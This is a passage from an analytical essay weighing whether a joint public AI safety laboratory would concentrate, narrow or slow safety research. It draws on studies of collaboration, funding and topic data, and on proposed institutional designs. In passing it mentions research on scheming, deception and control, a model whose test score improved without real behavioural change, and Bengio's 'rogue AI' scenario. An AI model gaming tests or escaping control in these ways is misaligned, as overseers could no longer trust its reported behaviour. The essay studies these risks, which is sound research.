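Chen and colleagues count a team split between two universities in the same city as remote, while Lin and colleagues count it as local, so some of the "remote" teams that did well after 2015 could easily have met in person. The latest papers had also had little time to collect citations, which makes the index least reliable for the years in dispute.

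Neither study covers the period since the pandemic, when remote work became routine. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, examined 1.6 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before journal review. After 2020, co-authors worked further apart, and preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 received fewer citations in their first year. Venturini and colleagues suggest that the loss of face-to-face contact lowered the quality of research, but they measured an average across all preprints and did not show that remote teams caused the fall in citations. Many other things changed in those years, and in Lin and colleagues' older data, papers by distant teams received more citations.

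So better tools may have removed an already small disadvantage, but the evidence is mixed. None of these studies suggests that moving everyone to one city would transform the output of AI safety research.

### Hoos and Irgens's case for a single centre

Hoos and Irgens write that CERN was part of Europe's response to losing its best scientists to the United States after the Second World War. In their view, it succeeded partly because it gathered enough talent, money and equipment in one place to tackle hard problems. Scientists also worked there for a time and then took what they had learned back to their home institutions.

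They believe that Europe faces a similar problem today, because many of its AI researchers work for American companies, and that a series of supercomputers would not bring them together. The university association CESAER summarises their article, *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), as a call for "more than distributed computing investments". Petropoulos and colleagues list money, computing power and "concentrated talent" as the three things that European AI projects have lacked.

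Hoos and Irgens are right that computing time is no substitute for colleagues. The Paris study supports this, since laboratories found new partners by sharing buildings. A well-known centre might also attract researchers who would not return to Europe for a small university group with remote access to a shared computer.

CERN's success is weaker evidence for a single site. Hoos and Irgens give six reasons for that success, only one of which is concentration, and we cannot tell from one laboratory how much each reason mattered. CERN also concentrates its accelerators much more than its physicists. The visits that Hoos and Irgens praise work because people go home afterwards. Hoos and Irgens mainly want Europe to be independent in technology, and a centre could serve that aim well while doing little for safety.

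### Guarding sensitive models

Safety researchers may need to study models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The Centre for Future Generations argues that a centralised laboratory could enforce strict security and set each person's level of access according to their work.

All else being equal, keeping copies of a model's weights at fewer sites lowers the risk of theft. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site. If ten sites hold copies and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is robbed in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A single site might also be safer than each of the ten, because the laboratory could spend its whole security budget there. But a site that held every sensitive model would be a more attractive target, and one successful attack could expose all of them.

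This is a better argument for concentrating the weights than the researchers. Researchers could study guarded weights remotely, as they already study public ones through the National Deep Inference Fabric. Remote connections give attackers another way in, so researchers might have to visit in person for the most sensitive work. Most other safety research could continue elsewhere. One plan from the Centre for Future Generations also separates people from machines, with one hub for researchers and one to five others for computing.

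Security depends on how many people have access to a model as well as how many places hold it. A campus where 1,000 people can copy a model is probably less secure than three sites where 20 people can. But if a laboratory restricts access tightly, its staff can't talk freely about their work, which is the main reason for bringing them together. A secure AI laboratory might have to put barriers between people in the same building, like those between the Manhattan Project's sites.

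### How many people need to be in one place?

The average distance between two laboratories on the Paris campus was only 170 metres, yet sharing a building made a large difference. If proximity works mainly within a building, a campus of 2,000 people would not bring most of them into regular contact. Three sites with a few hundred researchers each could offer many of the benefits of a single campus, as long as each site had enough people with different skills and enough engineers to support them. Researchers would have fewer chances to meet colleagues at the other two sites, but nobody could get to know 2,000 colleagues well on a single campus either.

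A single site also excludes people who cannot or will not move, perhaps because of a visa, a partner's job or a sick parent. Suppose a laboratory wants to hire the best 200 researchers in a field, and 60% of them will not relocate. It can hire only 80 and has to fill the other 120 posts with people lower on its list. A single site would be the better choice only if working remotely made researchers considerably less productive. If those who stay away mostly come from a few countries or traditions, the laboratory also loses some variety.

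Short meetings can provide part of what a permanent site offers. Catalini cites an experiment in which randomly chosen scientists from one university spent 90 minutes in a room together, which made them 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. LSE's *Scientific conferences: why meeting face to face still matters* (2023) describes a survey in which physicists, including a group that had previously wanted fewer conferences, came to value them more after six months of lockdown. Visits and conferences would not give junior researchers daily supervision, but their home institutions could.

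Regular mixing might be better than permanent proximity for producing unusual ideas. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports that, among teams of the same size, those whose members came from more separate groups of past co-authors produced more disruptive work. A team of six counts as one group if all its members have written papers together, and as three if it is made up of three pairs of co-authors who have never worked with the other pairs. The study relies on a version of the disputed disruption index, so its result is uncertain. If it is right, a joint laboratory would benefit most when people first arrived from different places, and some of that benefit would fade as they wrote papers together.

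### One city or one organisation?

Researchers can work near each other without having the same employer. Lin and colleagues counted a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University as local because both are in Pittsburgh, so their results are not evidence for merging the two universities. The tacit knowledge in Collins's study also passed between separate laboratories, through visits and job changes.

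A city could host several independent safety groups that share a computer but have their own directors and budgets. Their members could meet often, and someone who disagreed with their director about an idea could pursue it in another group without moving house. In a single organisation with one agenda, that person might have to leave the city or drop the idea. Having separate groups would probably lead to more duplicated work and make it harder to control access to sensitive models, but it would let several directors choose which questions to study.

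Letting each safety group keep its own funding and director would not completely protect the variety of research. The Paris laboratories were already separate groups, and their research still grew more alike once they shared a building. Safety groups that met every day would probably influence one another in the same way.

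## Would a joint laboratory narrow or slow AI safety research as it stands now?

How much a joint laboratory could narrow AI safety research depends on how widely the field's people, money and topics are already spread. Several hundred people work on technical safety full time, most of them in small organisations. But one funder supplies most of the charitable money, and most published papers cover a few topics.

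### Who does the research and who pays for it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Grouping the organisations on its list by type gives these totals:

| Employer | Full-time staff, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build frontier models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta) | 90 | 15% |
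| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| University groups | About 130 | 22% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes | About 330 | 55% |

The figure for companies is probably too low. It comes from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and it leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time. Several readers also thought the counts of 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind were too low.

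The government figure is out of date. Nearly all of it comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release and now reports more than 100 technical staff. The institute has £66 million a year, early access to companies' models and priority on Britain's public supercomputers. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

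Publications come from a much wider group of people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on its title and abstract. The model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety, and safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. A broader definition gives a larger share. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,178 papers on risk and reliability from a set of 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight.

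Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, together at most a tenth of the total. Even dedicated safety organisations account for a shrinking share. In 2026 the analysts could link only 150 of 954 safety papers to an organisation or funder on their list. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and counting only conference papers leaves out the preprints, reports and blog posts in which much safety research appears. Still, many people outside the familiar organisations now seem to work on AI safety.

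Charitable funding is far more concentrated. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders donated in 2025. For 2026, it forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient out of about $1.8 billion. These figures are best guesses and count some grants twice. They include money for policy and training but exclude government funding and companies' spending on their own research.

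*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events in the field's history, suggests instead that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But the grants it itemises for 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, less than the bulletin estimates Coefficient alone gave in 2025, so the dataset probably missed a lot of private giving.

Outside companies and governments, one private funder already has great influence over which research approaches continue. A joint laboratory with new public money would give researchers another source of funding, as long as governments did not close their own programmes to pay for it.

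### Which topics get most of the work

The conference analysis put each safety paper into one of 17 categories. The table shows the six largest and several of the smaller ones.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness: keeping a model reliable when someone tampers with its inputs | 298 | 13% |
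| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI whose work people cannot fully check | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Control: limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms: models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it | 5 | 0.2% |

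The four largest topics account for 73% of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023.

A topic with few papers is not necessarily neglected. The classifier put each paper in only one category, so it may have counted some model-organism studies as deception papers. Control has only nine papers, but the AI Security Institute lists it among its research areas, and Redwood Research, a Californian nonprofit, specialises in it. Hundreds of interpretability papers could depend on the same assumption about how models work, so a large count does not guarantee variety.

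In 2024 Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for safety research that AI companies were unlikely to do. They considered what the companies had published and whether each kind of research would improve the companies' products, help them with regulators or protect their reputations. They found that the companies had published little and had weak incentives in three areas: model organisms, systems of several interacting AIs, and designs intended to be safe from the start. The conference counts suggest that the first two areas are still small, at least in formal publications.

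The companies' interests may also shift. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety made up a falling share of Anthropic's published output. It notes that the share may have fallen because Anthropic is publishing more about its products, so the trend does not prove that the company does less safety research.

### Why no single method is enough to rely on

Variety in research methods matters partly because researchers know of no method sufficient to make advanced AI safe. Recent results from Anthropic also suggest that it is hard to guess which methods will work.

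Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of making older Claude models behave better in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. An obvious method, training a model on cases like those in the test, raised its score but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise other people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

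A director who had to choose one method in advance might well have chosen to train on cases like the test. Judged by the test alone, that choice would have looked right, because only the separate audits showed that the improvement was narrow. A laboratory would therefore need some variety in its tests as well as its training methods.

The more successful methods haven't settled the question either. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

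One company did all this work, so a single organisation can evidently try several methods and publish disappointing results. But the work covered only one company's models, and someone else would have to test whether the methods work on models that another company trained differently.

Recent history also shows the risk of an approach depending on one organisation. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Scalable oversight lost its main institutional backer, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, but other groups kept working on it. By contrast, the mathematical study of idealised agents had depended heavily on one small nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned from technical research to policy and public communication in 2024. The approach has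 produced few notable events since.

### Would a public laboratory add an approach or absorb existing ones?

A public laboratory could contribute most by working on problems that companies have little reason to study. For instance, it might build model organisms or test how hundreds of AI agents from different companies behave together. It could also check companies' safety methods on models from several developers, which no developer can easily do alone.

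A joint laboratory would add much less if it hired interpretability researchers from universities to do interpretability under a new director. They might publish more papers with better computers, but fewer people would decide what to study.

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay about how the field should grow, warns that a government or a leading company could set the laboratory's goal too narrowly. Funders might then favour short-term engineering over basic science, leaving the field unprepared if current experimental methods stopped producing results. The essay proposes starting with small collaborations between disciplines and letting them grow into a shared institution. It acknowledges that academics are unlikely to organise such a project now, so this route may be too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

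The essay also cites the AI Security Institute as a centralised body with a clear purpose that still leaves room for scientific curiosity. The institute built a new team inside government and has set aside more than £15 million in grants for research elsewhere, partly through a fund called the Alignment Project. It seems to be adding to the field more than absorbing it, although some of its staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

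The laboratory's size could narrow the field even if it absorbed nobody. The Centre for Future Generations' plan has a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. If a quarter of that went to the basic science of trustworthy AI, it would be at least €2.5 billion a year, more than all the charitable giving forecast in the bulletin for 2026. Much of the money would buy hardware, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in research staff. Even so, students would probably train for the laboratory's jobs, and other governments might decide that safety research no longer needed their money. An institute with £66 million a year has much less power to narrow the field in these ways.

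### Are the existing groups too small?

The opposing view is that safety research already has plenty of separate groups, many of them too small to do much. More than half of the organisations in the 2025 headcount had five or fewer full-time staff. The genealogy lists 24 new organisations in 2024, many of them specialist groups of one to five people.

Independent researchers and small organisations can now use shared services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric to study public models much larger than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* is therefore too pessimistic when it describes them as mostly limited to models on GPT-2's scale. But a service that runs finished models doesn't help a group that needs to train a large one.

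Ho and colleagues argue that a joint laboratory would speed up research by giving it more resources and better coordination. They expect its members to share information faster and its reputation to attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. One team of engineers could maintain tools for everyone, and researchers would be less likely to spend a year on something a colleague had already tried.

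Nobody seems to have measured directly how much work separate groups currently duplicate, but patterns of co-authorship give some indication. *What holds AI safety together?* examined 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors, more than 95% of whom belonged to a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most papers but were relatively insular, and universities did more to link the field. The researchers chose the papers by hand, and readers objected that 200 was too few and that the sample left out many papers from training programmes.

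If the pattern is right, the worst duplication is probably between rival companies, which have commercial reasons to hide their work. University groups can read each other's papers and often collaborate on them. A joint laboratory without the companies could share tools and help small groups reach a useful size, but it would do little about experiments that companies repeat in secret.

### Drawing researchers away from the companies

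Ho and colleagues worry that a joint laboratory would take safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Researchers who work beside the developers understand the models and the training process better. If they leave, the company may have too few people to recognise a problem before it releases a model. Chatham House adds that outside researchers would find it harder to watch for risks as they arise.

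The field is small enough for a joint laboratory's hiring to matter. If the laboratory hired 200 of the 600 people in the 2025 headcount, taking the same proportion from every kind of employer, the four frontier companies would lose about 30 of their 90 safety researchers.

Ho and colleagues suggest advisory roles or dual appointments, in which researchers keep their company jobs and also work for the laboratory. If those 30 people divided their time equally between the two, the companies would lose the equivalent of 15 full-time researchers instead of 30. They would also bring the laboratory first-hand knowledge of how companies train models. Ho and colleagues think the problem might shrink if applying safety methods became a routine job, separate from research and development, because companies would then keep their own practitioners regardless of who did the research.

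Dual appointments also have drawbacks. A researcher with two employers may know things that one employer forbids them to tell the other, and should not judge whether the company's latest model is safe. Such researchers also carry habits and assumptions between organisations. In the co-authorship study, people with several affiliations were fewer than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of the quarter who did most to connect the others. More dual appointments would spread good methods faster but might also make groups think more alike.

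A joint laboratory may hurt universities and nonprofits more than companies. Chatham House notes that a public laboratory could offer academics and students an alternative to a career at a big technology company, but it might struggle to match the companies' pay and access to models, so it could recruit mainly from universities and nonprofits. Losing two researchers might force a nonprofit with four to close, possibly ending work on its approach, while a company with 40 safety researchers can survive the same loss.

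Recruiting from outside the field would reduce both problems. The analysts could not link 804 safety papers from 2026 to any listed organisation or funder, which suggests that many suitable people already exist. A safety laboratory might grow mainly through newcomers, as research around the Diamond synchrotron did, but they would need time and experienced supervisors.

### Slow to create and hard to change

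In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argued that central international institutions tend to be slow and brittle. They were writing about bodies that make or enforce rules, but some of their reasons also apply to laboratories.

Cihon and colleagues draw their examples of slowness from treaties. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. Trade negotiations that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Cihon and colleagues expect talks to be especially slow when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI.

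Cihon and colleagues use "brittle" to mean that a central body may fail to adapt when circumstances change. Companies can also influence it more cheaply because they have only one body to lobby. If it fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in better proposals, and if it survives without being useful, it can block those proposals. A scattered system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. Cihon and colleagues also think brittleness depends more on design than on centralisation, and suggest remedies such as regular renegotiation and expiry dates.

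A laboratory is easier to set up than a regulator. Three countries could open one and let others join later, whereas a regulator's rules about dangerous AI work badly if the leading countries stay out, so negotiators need many signatures. But a laboratory may be harder to change once it exists, because it has specialist equipment and staff whose jobs depend on the original plan.

Delay would be expensive if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, a laboratory would open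 to the following conditions:

| Time needed to set up the laboratory | Doublings | Time horizon when it opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | About 270 hours, or seven working weeks |
| 18 months | 5 | About 860 hours, or five working months |
| 3 years | 10 | About 27,600 hours, or more than 13 working years |

At the recent pace, time horizons would grow 1,024-fold in three years. This is an extrapolation from a trend that may not continue, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. But even at a third of that pace, time horizons would grow about tenfold in three years. A research plan written into a founding treaty would concern models that almost nobody still used when the laboratory opened.

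Existing groups would carry on their research while governments negotiated, so a slow start would not delay their work unless funders held back grants in expectation of the new laboratory or senior researchers spent those years on planning committees. ITER's delays, for example, did not stop private companies from trying other kinds of fusion reactor. The more likely harm is that the laboratory would open too late to help.

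Governments could avoid part of the delay by building on an existing institution, an option that Ho and colleagues leave open. The AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff within about three years. Only one government had to agree to it, but several national institutes could start by sharing tests and renting computers together while their governments negotiated anything larger.

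### What changes if AI does the research?

AI models can now do part of the research themselves, which may weaken the case for a large joint staff. If five researchers can direct AI agents to write code and run experiments, they need a big engineering department less. Small independent groups would become more capable, and processors would matter more than people. Shared computers would also fill up faster, because twenty agents can request far more experiments in a day than one researcher can. The committee that allocates computer time would therefore have more power.

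More agents would not necessarily bring more variety. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

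Those habits would be a particular problem in AI safety. Agents that reuse existing ideas would probably add to interpretability and alignment training, where they have the most papers to imitate, and neglect approaches that few people have tried. An agent that prefers its own output is also a poor judge of which approach to drop. A laboratory might run thousands of agents and get many versions of the same idea, much as copies of one language model all began their search at the centre of the map.

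Epoch's tasks were not safety research, and its finding may soon be out of date because models are improving so quickly. For now, it supports using AI to run experiments chosen by people with different ideas. A joint laboratory could do that, and so could separate groups with access to a shared computer. Either would be wise to use models from several companies and have people check the conclusions.

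### Would merging the rival developers buy time?

Brundage would answer the worry about speed with his argument that a merged project with a clear lead could pause for safety and still stay ahead. Such a project would also reduce the danger from a small rival that ignored safety to catch up, because ignoring safety would not be enough to close a very large gap.

How much time a merger would give developers for safety work depends on the size of their lead. If three companies merge and their nearest rival is 12 months behind, they can pause for four months to fix a safety problem and still be eight months ahead. If a fourth company is only one month behind, the same pause puts that company in front. Merging the leaders therefore gives them little extra time unless nearly all strong developers join or accept limits. A laboratory that did only safety research would give them no extra time this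 way, because the companies would go on competing.

Brundage's plan would also reduce the variety of safety research more than any safety-only laboratory would. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have separate safety teams that can try different methods on different frontier models. In a merged project, one management could choose the method for all of them. Brundage also considers compartmentalising some discoveries so that a leak or defection would reveal less. He recognises that this could damage the project's culture and make the project harder for outsiders to trust.

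Even so, an extra year might be worth losing some independent teams if several companies would otherwise build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. But Brundage says that he isn't sure the idea is the right one, and that it still lacks a detailed plan that would suit both companies and governments.

### Is enforcement the real bottleneck?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who works on AI safety in France, regards the CERN idea as a distraction. He thinks the main obstacles to AI safety are enforcement and political will, not a shortage of research. In his view, a new public laboratory that built its own models would probably stay two or three generations behind the leading companies and do little for safety. Merging all the companies and pausing might help a great deal, but he considers that unrealistic.

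Segerie would begin with an international treaty that sets "red lines", things nobody may let an AI system do. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would then check that countries and companies complied. He points out that governments have often agreed on the principle first and worked out the technical details later. The EU passed its AI Act before it had settled every threshold, and countries strengthened the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals over time.

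Segerie is right that research has little effect if companies can ignore it. A laboratory might discover that a training method is unsafe and have no power to stop anyone from using it. If he is also right that governments have limited attention for AI, years of negotiation over a laboratory could delay a treaty that would do more good.

But inspectors need reliable tests, and researchers don't yet have them for some of the most important risks. In the Claude experiments, a model could do better on a test without doing better in a separate audit. An inspector who relied on the first test would have approved the model. Governments could ban very large training runs without solving this problem, because they can measure computing power. But to let a company build a powerful system and be confident it was safe, they would need better methods than anyone has now, preferably ones the company did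 not design.

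## Which designs keep several approaches alive inside a joint body?

A joint laboratory can keep several approaches going only if no single person or committee can close them all. Existing plans and programmes differ in who has that power, and some set one agenda for all their researchers even though the researchers stay in their own countries.

### Programme directors at a single hub

In its 2024 plan for a European laboratory, the Centre for Future Generations calls for three to ten research programmes running at the same time. Researchers would work at one hub, with their computers at one to five others. One programme might study interpretability, while others might combine neural networks with explicit logic or build systems that provably stay within set limits. The Centre wants several programmes because it thinks private companies mostly copy one another, which leaves their approaches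 "strongly correlated along the path of least resistance".

The Centre concedes that a decentralised laboratory might have more diverse opinions and experiment more. It still prefers a single hub because it expects scarce researchers to achieve more together, which is much the same reason Hoos and Irgens give. Most of the variety in approaches would therefore have to come from the programmes themselves.

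In their 2025 blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues took their method of running programmes from ARPA, the American defence research agency whose computer network preceded the internet. ARPA, now called DARPA, hires programme directors with ambitious ideas and leaves most decisions to them. The European version would work like this:

1. The laboratory invites proposals, either on any topic or within a field it has chosen.
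2. A candidate director spends three months refining a plan with a panel of outside experts, who then recommend whether to approve it.
3. The laboratory's leaders make the decision and set the level of secrecy.
4. The director either pays groups at universities and companies to do the work or runs an in-house team. Sensitive work almost always stays in-house.
5. The programme ends after five to seven years, and the laboratory publishes or licenses the results.

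Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if about one programme in ten reached its goal. If each programme has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 73% with three programmes and 35% with ten. Getting that chance below 10% would take 22 programmes, and splitting the same budget among them would give each less than half the money it would get if there were ten.

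The programmes might not be independent, however. The director of research appoints the expert panels, and the executive director can dismiss the director of research, so two people could shape every programme. The blueprint protects the programmes somewhat by keeping member governments out of everyday funding decisions, since governments might favour projects that help their own industries. It also bars the leaders from adding layers of management above the programme directors without the governments' consent. A separate board would advise on the choice of the first programmes, but its members would propose their own successors, which could keep one outlook in place for a long time.

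A programme can also have many teams that depend on one central assumption. Petropoulos and colleagues cite Safeguarded AI, run by the British research agency ARIA, as an example of the kind of programme they want. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on abstract mathematics, formal verification (proving that software meets its specification) and how people would use the results. Much of that work will be of little use if nobody can give mathematical guarantees about advanced AI.

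The laboratory would build frontier models as well as study safety, and both would need the same chips. The blueprint reserves at least a quarter of staff spending and computing for foundational research, which limits how far other work can crowd it out. Under the 2024 plan, the laboratory would have 200,000 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, across up to five campuses. A quarter of them is 50,000, little more than one of the five campuses would hold. All the foundational programmes would have to share that minimum, while the rest could go to large models, applications and hardware.

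The reserve doesn't guarantee variety either, because one very large interpretability programme would satisfy it. It also covers work that isn't strictly for safety, because foundational work includes making models reason more reliably and state fewer falsehoods, which makes them more capable and easier to sell.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposed several laboratories instead of one. They would be independent nonprofits in different democracies, funded mostly by governments. They would develop AI systems that could defend people against a "rogue AI", a powerful system with harmful goals, whether or not a person gave it those goals. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories and set their safety standards, and might pool their computers and part of their funding.

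Bengio thinks research does best when groups pursue different approaches independently, share what they learn, and compete a little. He gives the example of deep learning, the method today's AI systems rely on, whose early advances came mainly from a few laboratories.

His other reasons concern safety and power. If one laboratory lost control of its system, the others could fight it with systems of similar ability. If a single country held the most capable AI and its democracy collapsed, everyone would be in danger. These arguments apply to laboratories that build extremely powerful systems, as Bengio's would have to, because a defensive AI must be at least as capable as its opponent. They are much weaker against a laboratory that only studies existing models.

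The two main parts of the plan also conflict. Laboratories that share all their progress will have systems of similar ability, but a flaw in a shared training method could make them all go wrong in the same way. To keep their approaches different, the laboratories would have to avoid adopting each other's best methods, which is hard when they are trying to stay equally capable.

Secrecy is another weakness. Bengio would keep much of the research confidential so that attackers could not design ways around the defences. The laboratories could check one another's work, but few outsiders could. In Zollman's terms, the laboratories would form something close to a complete network, so a misleading result would reach all of them quickly, and hardly anyone outside could correct it.

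In 2022, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposed a design between these two. Its Multilateral AI Research Institute would have a laboratory and satellite centres, and would cover AI research in general. The satellites add variety if their directors can choose their own topics and keep their funding when the main laboratory disagrees. If headquarters approves their budgets project by project, the design is hardly different from a single laboratory.

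### RAISE, a virtual institute with a joint agenda

The European Commission intends RAISE to fulfil its promise of a "CERN for AI", according to Science|Business' *AI in Science strategy will bring “structure” to spending*. RAISE has no campus. In October 2026 it opened an online hub where researchers can look for data, computing power and expertise (EGI's *RAISE Hub*, 2026). The same month, companies including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind made the first pledges under a scheme that covers support such as computing and access to models (The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026).

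Most of RAISE helps scientists in other fields use AI. It has a working group on trustworthy AI, but RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* describes its subject as the openness, integrity and reproducibility of scientific research, which is different from controlling very capable systems.

One part of RAISE pays for basic research on AI itself. Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, which reproduces the official call for proposals, describes a single grant of €17 million for a "virtual institute" made up of leading laboratories. The members stay where they are and together write a five-year research agenda, with targets and milestones, to guide their joint projects and the PhD students they supervise together. The agenda covers fundamental AI research and need not include safety.

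The Commission has centralised part of the research agenda but left the researchers dispersed. Four groups of laboratories applied. Two dropped out on formal grounds, and the other two scored high enough for funding, but there was money for only one. Funding both would have cost €34 million and produced two agendas.

This does little harm with a budget of €17 million, because European researchers have many other sources of money. The winners also have to invite other laboratories to collaborate during the first year. But a version a hundred times larger would greatly influence what European AI researchers study, without requiring any of them to move.

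European Pharmaceutical Review reports that the Commission has earmarked €600 million to secure access to the planned gigafactories for researchers and start-ups. That is about 35 times the virtual institute's budget, and users of the hardware need not adopt the institute's agenda.

### The Alignment Project's first 60 grants

The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the closest thing to a joint fund for independent safety research. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 it had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

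According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. Researchers can also receive computing credits and discuss their work with an alignment specialist at the institute. The fund offered up to £5 million in credits at its launch, according to DIGIT.

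The projects start from different ideas. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the rules under which AI systems operate. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Because these projects could fail for unrelated reasons, a funder worried about correlated failure should want this kind of mix.

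It is too early to say whether the fund has sped up research. The winners learned of their grants in February 2026, and so far the fund has a varied set of projects rather than a body of findings.

UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately concentrated on areas the field underrates, and it also welcomed projects on problems outside the agenda. Even so, many of the agenda's questions concerned scalable oversight, especially "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. UK AISI explained that its own teams and collaborators had worked most on these subjects and that it wanted to develop the other areas further. A funder trying to broaden a field will still find it easiest to describe the problems its own staff know.

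Continuity is a more practical problem. The government had announced a second round for summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A group can't easily build a ten-year research programme on one grant of £450,000. In-house staff have more security, and a joint body that relied on grants would need to renew some for much longer periods.

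### Safeguards and how they fail

A founding agreement could include rules to protect a variety of research approaches, whichever design governments chose. Each rule has weaknesses that its drafters could reduce but probably not remove.

**Rival teams.** The laboratory could give an important question to two teams with separate leaders, as CERN does with ATLAS and CMS. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a faulty safety method works. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. If they share a test with a flaw that misleads both teams 10% of the time, both will be wrong about 11% of the time, even if each team's overall error rate is still 20%. The teams should therefore build their own tests, in addition to having separate leaders. The second team would also be vulnerable in a budget crisis, because it looks wasteful until the first makes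 a mistake. The laboratory could guarantee both budgets until the study ends.

**Reserved computing.** An operator could set aside part of a shared machine for unpopular approaches. On the cluster of 10,000 processors described earlier, a tenth of a year's computing time would be 8.76 million processor-hours. That is enough for 175 projects of 50,000 hours each, but less than half of what one 90-day training run on the whole cluster would use. A reserve of this size can sustain small projects, but a successful one would have no room to scale up unless the operator also let it compete for a large allocation.

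The allocation committee also has to decide what counts as unpopular, because applicants will describe ordinary projects as neglected if that gets them computing time. It could use counts of papers and grants as a rough starting point. It would also need a rule against lending the reserved hours to popular projects, even when the machine is busy.

A joint body with several funders can support more approaches if each funder has its own selection panel. The Alignment Project has 16 backers, including the institute itself, but applicants go through one selection process, so a rejected applicant loses access to all the pooled money. The backers could instead put half their money into the joint fund and award the rest through their own panels, each able to approve a project without the others' agreement.

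Even separate panels may not judge independently, because a small field has few qualified reviewers. Bengio, for example, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and founded one of the organisations the project funds. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and there is no sign that anyone judged their own, but any other funder would probably want advice from many of the same people. Funders with a different purpose may add more variety. The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, offers grants, offices and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* presents these as a response to the centralisation of AI, though the institute prefers projects that put AI at their centre.

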